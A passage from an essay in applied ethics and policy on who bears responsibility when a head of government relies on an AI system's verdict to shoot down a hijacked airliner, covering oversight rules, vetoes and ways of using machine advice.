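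| Compensation | Someone pays or makes repairs, whether or not anyone was at fault | Delay, unless the state agrees beforehand to pay |
| Prevention | Those who build, buy and use the system keep it from doing harm | Each assumes that the others have checked it |

Public accountability is the most at risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain that when governments automate decisions, discretion moves from the officials who deal directly with the public to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies. They cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who couldn't or wouldn't explain the mistakes of the welfare systems they ran for American states. Choosing the value of k also takes discretion, and a cabinet could leave that choice to a supplier without noticing.

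Someone also has to give the account. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* uses the philosopher Michael McKenna's picture of responsibility as a conversation. The person affected by an act demands an answer, and the person who acted justifies it, excuses it or admits that it was wrong. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a 2022 paper argues that a machine could at best supply the causal history of its output. Chatbots will now write a justification for anyone who asks, but a chatbot didn't give the order, so it has no wrongdoing of its own to admit.

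The head of government can take part in the conversation, though perhaps not all of it. If she followed the system because of its record, she can honestly tell a passenger's brother why she trusted it, but if he asks why it was right to kill his sister, she has no answer. That gap remains even though everyone knows who gave the order.

Failures to prevent harm are harder to notice. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe managers who sincerely believe that a product's harms are none of their business, and soldiers who know the law but can't use a new weapon lawfully because they lack the training or the capacity to resist pressure from above. These failures occur long before any disaster, so nobody in these examples is dodging blame for one.

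### The captain asleep in her cabin

In a May 2026 chapter on military command, Filler argues that if AI leaves nobody accountable, it is because institutions chose this, deliberately or negligently, and not because the technology requires it. His model is the US Navy, whose regulations make a captain responsible for her ship even while she is asleep. If the crew negligently cause a collision, the navy relieves her of command, because she should have built a crew that could act responsibly without her. Filler thinks the same applies when a commander hands a task to a machine.

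Sparrow would reply that this only makes the commander the one who is treated unfairly. Filler answers that the commander has to know when the system is reliable and why, and that otherwise she hasn't earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. That standard is fair to an admiral who has had months to study a system, but harder on a head of government who took office last week and inherited hers. Even so, somebody chose to give her the system without preparing her to use it, so Filler's claim about institutions still holds, though it doesn't settle which person in the institution is to blame.

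The captain's example also applies only to failures. A leader who is right to have the plane shot down hasn't failed, so naval principles give no reason to remove her, but Walzer wanted her to face some penalty anyway.

Filler separates keeping a record from being accountable. A log might show the system's estimate of p, the options it rejected, and the minute at which the leader read the verdict. Purely human decisions often leave less of a record, since people under stress forget things and misremember their reasons. An inquiry can use the log to question the leader, but she still has to appear and answer.

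He worries most about what he calls moral insulation. Layers of calculation, confidence scores and checks separate a leader from a killing until she feels that the violence was technically authorised and not really hers. In agency laundering she hides her part from other people, whereas here she loses sight of it herself. Filler adds that reducing several possible futures to a single number can make an attack look like routine risk management. A leader who reads 0.6 on a screen may stop thinking about the other 0.4. The volunteers who read ChatGPT's advice on the footbridge likewise didn't realise how much it had influenced them.

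### Can refusing the machine dirty her hands too?

Nick (2019) argues in *The Problem of Dirty Hands in Democracies* that nobody facing a dirty-hands conflict can come out clean, whichever option they choose. This gives some support to Filler's counterpoint that refusing a better machine can also dirty a commander's hands.

But harm that a machine would have prevented isn't always a wrong. If the commander knew that the system was better and had no good reason to refuse it, she made the wrong decision. That is negligence rather than dirty hands, which requires that she did what she ought to have done. If she was right to refuse because nobody had tested the system properly, it isn't obvious that she wronged the people it would have saved. Similarly, when patients die while regulators are still testing a drug that turns out to work, we don't usually say that the regulators wronged them.

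Filler describes the refused system as "less proven", and elsewhere says that commanders may not use a system that they can't reliably understand in its setting. So his counterpoint applies only to systems that are less proven but still reliably understood. Even fewer cases qualify because it can take many trials to show that a system makes fewer mistakes than humans. Suppose human controllers wrongly identify a harmless plane as a threat in 4 alerts out of 1,000, and a new system gets through 300 trial alerts without a mistake. The system's true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, which is worse than the humans' rate. It would need around 750 trials without a mistake to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it beats the humans.

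A system for estimating p might one day pass such a test, and a leader who then ignored its estimates would be risking other people's lives for no good reason. But no number of trials could show that its moral verdicts are reliable, so she does nothing wrong by refusing to accept them.

### The nearest human

Moral insulation shifts blame from people to a machine, but blame can also land on the wrong person. Karen Yeung calls this a "moral crumple zone", a phrase the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined. A human operator with little control takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

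One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that height suddenly had to take over. They made serious errors. But focusing on those errors draws attention away from a design that reduced pilots' practice and then required them to take control at an especially difficult moment.

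*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* distinguishes difficulty in finding out who is to blame from a misalignment of control. Crumple zones are a case of misalignment, because investigators can easily name someone, but that person had little control over what happened. In the airliner case, this might be an officer with four seconds to stop an automatic launch, or the duty adviser who relayed the verdict. Filler notices the same pattern in armed forces, where senior leaders say they lacked knowledge or control and accountability falls on their subordinates.

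By contrast, the law of command responsibility can hold leaders liable for crimes they didn't order. After the Second World War, an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines, although the prosecution hadn't proved that he ordered them and he had lost contact with many of his units. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, sets narrower conditions. A military commander is liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew about the crimes or consciously ignored information that clearly pointed to them.

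This doctrine is hard to apply to machines because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a machine can't have the intent that crimes normally require. If an air-defence system destroyed the plane by itself, there might be no subordinate's crime for the leader to have prevented. If the machine only advised her, prosecutors wouldn't need the doctrine, because people who order crimes are liable for the order itself. The leader is therefore more legally exposed when a machine advises her than when it acts by itself. National courts would normally handle a peacetime hijacking in any case.

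### Following the airliner decision back

Suppose the system puts the chance of an attack at 0.6 and recommends shooting down the plane, and the head of government gives the order. Investigators later find that the passengers had retaken the cockpit two minutes before the missile hit.

The leader can't simply blame the estimate, because one harmless plane doesn't show that it was wrong. If a system gives an estimate of 0.6 for each of ten planes, about four should turn out to be harmless. She has to defend accepting a 40 per cent chance of killing 160 people for nothing. If the estimate came from a corrupted data feed that she had no reason to doubt, she has an excuse for the mistake, but she still owes the public an account. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* discusses a radiologist who defers to a system whose reasoning is hidden from her, and proposes that people in such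 cases take the responsibility on themselves. A leader could do that on the day the plane is shot down, before anyone has established a fault.

The adviser who relayed the verdict is responsible for how she relayed it. If she said "the system says it's right" and left out the 0.6, or didn't mention that she had seen the verdict flip when a colleague reworded the question, she helped cause the decision and should answer for what she left out. If she passed on everything she knew, blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for an automated system's failure that she had little control over.

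Filler holds developers responsible for foreseeable limits and biases. Sparrow's reasoning implies that a company that disclosed those limits has passed the risk on to the buyer. That seems right for a known error rate in estimating p. It is less convincing when the product labels killing people "right" or "wrong" and the company knows that no test could support the label, because a warning in the manual doesn't make such a product reasonable to sell.

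The ministry that bought the system had time that the leader lacked. Oimann and Tollon describe an argument by Johannes Himmelreich that a commander with no control over a particular harm may still control the *risk* of it. Officials at the ministry controlled the risk for years. They could have tested the data feeds, asked who had set k, written a right to explanations into the contract, and made every new head of government practise with the system. If the shooting resulted from a fault that this work would have found, the ministry deserves more blame than the leader. She may share the ministry's blame if she ran the ministry or cut its budget. The state should pay the families in either case, and needn't wait to find out who was at fault.

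One person's share of the responsibility doesn't reduce another's. Even if the ministry was negligent, the leader is still just as responsible for accepting the 40 per cent.

### Do the voters share the dirt?

A head of government acts in her citizens' name, and several philosophers think that this dirties their hands along with hers. Nick quotes Dennis Thompson, who says that officials do wrong with our consent and "not only in our name but on our principles". David Archard calls the public the true author of what its politicians do. Nick thinks such claims treat citizens too much alike. She holds that citizens' hands are dirty to the extent that they voluntarily take part in, or contribute to, the decision or the wider democratic process. A campaigner who demanded the air-defence adviser would share more of the responsibility than someone who merely voted, and a child would share none.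 Someone who voted for the other side might still share a little, for taking part.

The machine makes Thompson's phrase hard to apply. Citizens can hardly have acted on their principles if the principle was a value of k that came from a supplier's training data and nobody, including the cabinet, could state it.

A government might know k and have good reason to hide it. If k is 5, the threshold rule permits shooting down a plane with 160 people aboard once the chance of an attack reaches 27 per cent. With 400 aboard, the chance must reach 67 per cent. Hijackers who knew this would choose the larger plane. Nick notes that such secrecy can create a second dirty-hands problem, because it damages the democratic process. Her example is the British government's secret contact with the IRA under John Major, which leaked in 1993. But a government can share a secret k with a parliamentary committee,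 whose members can approve or reject it for the public, as long as it has found out what k is.

Citizens can still share responsibility for a decision whose reasons are hidden from them. Voters who knew the system was opaque and supported it anyway chose to run that risk, much as the ministry did. They would share the dirt of letting an opaque system guide a decision about who should die, though not of weighing these passengers against the people in the stadium. Voters whose government told them the system was neutral and well understood would bear much less responsibility, because they never agreed to what it was actually doing. If the government said after the shooting that nobody could explain the verdict, and these voters re-elected it with the same system in place, they would bear more responsibility for the next such decision.

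## What do present rules require, and how could a leader use a machine's verdict?

Almost no law covers how a government should use a machine that advises on dirty-hands decisions. The existing rules cover weapons, nuclear launches and certain civilian uses of AI. Most of them require a person to be involved, but they differ on whether that person has to make the decision, understand the system, or just be able to stop it. A leader could comply with all of these rules and still be wrong about the airliner, so they don't settle the moral question.

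### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term". The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. If the weapon is "operator-supervised", a person must be able to stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Only semi-autonomous weapons require an operator to choose the targets.

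The directive requires technical understanding. Operators need training in what the system can and can't do, and the relevant staff must be able to explain the technology. An officer could meet these requirements without having any view on whether a particular killing was justified. Much of the human judgement comes earlier. Three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces use them. The deputy secretary can waive these approvals when the military need is urgent.

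The directive applies only to weapons, so it probably wouldn't cover software used only to advise a president that shooting down a plane was right.

The 2023 wording may not last, so anyone relying on it would need to check for a newer version. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering a rewrite. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defence secretary, 90 days to issue it. Five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to Liang, the bill would also require the military to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Those records would help an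 inquiry establish what a machine had contributed to a killing.

Suppliers also try to set limits. Liang describes how the AI company Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which had already decided that vendors must accept "any lawful use", responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions.

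### Nuclear weapons

The use of nuclear weapons is the decision that states have come closest to promising to leave to a person, and it is also the closest to Walzer's supreme emergency. In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use these weapons. These are political commitments that no court can enforce. The Senate committee's draft would turn part of them into American law by banning AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but Liang notes that it wouldn't ban AI from nuclear targeting.

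A president could keep these promises and still do exactly what a machine recommended. They require a person to decide, but not to understand the advice. The 2022 wording goes further than the others because it also requires human involvement in *informing* the decision, but an officer reading a recommendation aloud could be enough to meet that requirement.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act is stricter about whether people can understand the system. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Those people must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. With some exceptions, two people must confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such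 as a network of facial recognition cameras, before anyone acts on it. In general, though, a person doesn't have to make each decision, only be able to understand the system and intervene.

The article applies only to high-risk systems, including some that employers, banks, police forces and courts use. Its duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for most of these uses. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A system that advises a government on hijacked airliners would almost certainly be exempt, so the EU has stricter oversight rules for software that sorts job applications than for software that recommends killing 160 people. This is mostly because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states.

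A government could still adopt Article 14 voluntarily. That would be a good start, but awareness of automation bias probably isn't enough to prevent it. Participants in the drone experiment knew that the robot could make mistakes, and most still deferred to it.

### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two more years discussing rules on lethal autonomous weapons. They will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A proposal by seven countries to start negotiating a rulebook failed. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The talks take place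 under a weapons convention with 128 member states, any one of which can block a decision.

For now, the Geneva decision doesn't require a human to decide, understand or intervene. A strong treaty on weapons that choose their own targets might still not cover a machine that only advises, even if leaders always followed its advice.

### Pope Leo's line

Pope Leo XIV wants a stricter limit. He told a meeting of AI scientists on 30 October that people must never delegate certain decisions (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). In Catholic Culture's English wording (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*), decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must stay under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". He also urged the states about to meet in Geneva to move towards a ban on lethal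 autonomous weapons.

Leo had given his reasons in his May encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), from the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), quotes his claim that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation", because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. People who don't share his faith could accept this argument, which is close to Susienka's view that someone should bear the weight of the decision.

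His position limits how a leader may use a machine's advice, but doesn't rule out asking for it. A leader who sees only the word "right" on a screen isn't informed. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes a line from the encyclical against delegating lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". A head of government who always followed an opaque adviser's recommendations would arguably be delegating in this sense, even if she gave every order herself.

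The argument is weaker if a machine makes better decisions than leaders, because more people would then die if we insisted on human control. Leo could reply that some decisions are ours to make even if we make them badly. That is a reason for a leader to keep the final say, but not to ignore a machine's output when it includes something she missed.

### Where people don't agree

Leo's limit depends on what is at stake. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who helped create the medical ethics program MedEthEx, propose one based on whether people agree on the ethics. In their part of Poulsen, Byford and colleagues' *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they say there may be cases where machines shouldn't make ethical decisions and act on them. They recommend keeping humans in the loop when, for example, "the ethics is not agreed upon".

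The airliner is such a case. Absolutists, utilitarians and German judges disagree about whether anyone may shoot it down, so under this rule an air-defence system mustn't fire by itself. But almost everyone would agree that somebody should warn the stadium and send fighter jets to take a look. A machine could do both immediately without asking, which might give the leader more time.

The rule works less well if no human can decide in time. Ben Byford, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues' paper, points out that in many fields people can't react fast enough to make a considered decision. He suggests a self-driving car may be safer if it never hands control to its passenger. If nobody can reach the head of government and the system holds fire, the plane hits the stadium. Whoever made holding fire the default has then decided the disputed question in favour of the plane's passengers.

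A government would also have to decide whose agreement counts. Even when people agree about what to do, someone may still be wronged. Suppose killing one innocent person would save a million. Most people who aren't absolutists would agree to it, so a government that followed majority opinion could let a machine do it. But the victim would still have a complaint, and nobody would have faced the decision. The Andersons' rule fits a plane carrying only attackers much better. The German judges accepted that the state could shoot down such a plane, and doing so isn't a dirty-hands case because no innocent passenger is wronged.

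The Andersons were writing about machines that act, but a version of their rule could work for advisers. Where people disagree about the ethics, the system could report what the disagreement depends on instead of giving a verdict. For example, if the chance of an attack is 0.6, the system could report that the threshold rule permits shooting as long as k is no more than 11.25, and let the leader decide the value of k.

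### A verdict that binds

At the other extreme, a law could require the head of government to carry out whatever verdict the system gave. Following the verdict would take almost no time, and the law would prevent her from sparing a plane because a friend was on board or shooting one down because an election was near. If the system really was right 90 per cent of the time and leaders 70 per cent, the law would save lives.

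But the government would then act on the system's mistakes, and nobody would be in a position to catch them. Admiral Woodward could hold fire in the Falklands because nothing compelled him to shoot when the profile and the rules allowed it. A wrong value of k would also affect every case in the same way, whereas different leaders make different mistakes.

Such a law would save time on the day, but Parliament would first need to examine the system far more thoroughly than it would examine an adviser. No examination could show that the system's moral verdicts were reliable. The law would also breach the nuclear commitments if it covered nuclear weapons.

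### Advice before or after she decides

If the verdict is only advice, it matters when the leader sees it. Seeing it before she forms her own view is quicker, and might stop her wasting several minutes on a misunderstanding. But she may then be unable to tell her own view from the machine's. People who read ChatGPT's advice on the footbridge dilemma shifted their judgements towards that advice, and most thought they would have reached the same judgement without it.

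She could instead write down her decision and her main reason before she sees the verdict. Agreement would then be worth more, because she couldn't have copied the system. An inquiry could also use the written decision to see whether the verdict had changed her mind.

Deciding first is only a partial safeguard. Participants in the drone experiment also answered first, and most of them still gave way. A leader could make giving way harder by changing her decision only if she can name a fact or reason she hadn't considered. This rule would sometimes stop her from following a correct but unexplained verdict.

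Waiting needn't add much delay, because the system can run while she thinks. But if she opens the verdict in the eighth minute and it differs from her own, she has two minutes to reconsider, so she should have settled beforehand what to do if the two still differ. One possible rule is to shoot only if both verdicts support it.

### A machine that can only forbid

That rule gives the machine a veto, like Arkin's governor, which can forbid killing but never require it. The rule has some appeal for a leader who usually starts out doubtful, because a "wrong" verdict that fits her doubts is more trustworthy than a "right" one.

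Suppose there are 1,000 crises, and shooting is justified in 200 of them. The leader judges 70 per cent of each kind of case correctly and the system 90 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. The results would be:

| Who decides | Unjustified shootings | Justified shootings that don't happen |
|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | 240 | 60 |
| The system, with a binding verdict | 80 | 20 |
| The leader, with the system as a veto | 24 | 74 |
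| The leader, with a coin toss as a veto | 120 | 130 |

Compared with a binding verdict, the veto prevents 56 more unjustified shootings but blocks 54 more justified ones. The veto is better if wrongly killing the passengers is worse than wrongly sparing them. But if shooting were justified in half the crises, the veto would prevent only 35 more unjustified shootings and block 135 more justified ones. Wrongly killing the passengers would then have to be almost four times as bad as wrongly sparing them for the veto to be better.

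The number of killings a veto prevents is a poor measure of its worth. The coin toss halves the number of unjustified shootings without any moral judgement, because it blocks half of all shootings, justified or not. A language model with omission bias could look similarly successful while people died in stadiums.

A veto could also make the leader careless. If she assumed that the machine would stop any bad order, and her own judgement became no better than a coin toss, unjustified shootings would rise from 24 to 40. She might also treat the absence of a veto as approval, which the system was never meant to give.

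When the leader has only minutes to act, a two-person override procedure like Arkin's could take up all of that time. If she can't override the machine at all, it decides whether to let the people in the stadium die.

### Asking for objections and facts

A leader can also use the system without asking for a verdict. She could tell it what she intends to do, then ask what would make that a mistake and how her staff could find out in the next few minutes. In the Falklands, a useful answer would have been that the aircraft's course matched an airliner's route. For the hijacked plane, it might be that one of the passengers had phoned home to say they were about to storm the cockpit.

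This requires much less trust in the machine's moral judgement. The staff can check the phone call with the airline or the family, and the leader can see for herself why it matters. She still has to weigh the passengers against the people in the stadium, and she can explain her decision afterwards in her own terms.

But a language model can produce a plausible objection to almost anything, and may get its facts wrong. Good reasons persuaded the British volunteers no more than a restatement of the facts did, so weak objections might move a leader too. The choice of objections can also amount to a hidden verdict, as it would if a system gave five reasons against shooting and none against holding fire. The leader should ask for the best case against each option and the source of every factual claim.

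This is the slowest way to use the system, since somebody has to read the objections and check the facts. If the leader has ten minutes and needs four to read and decide, six are left for checking. At two minutes per check, one member of staff can check three facts and three people can check nine. The leader could save time by hearing the moral objections to shooting down an airliner in her first week in office and working out what she thinks about k, since the objections will be much the same whichever plane it is. On the day, she would need to ask only about the particular plane.
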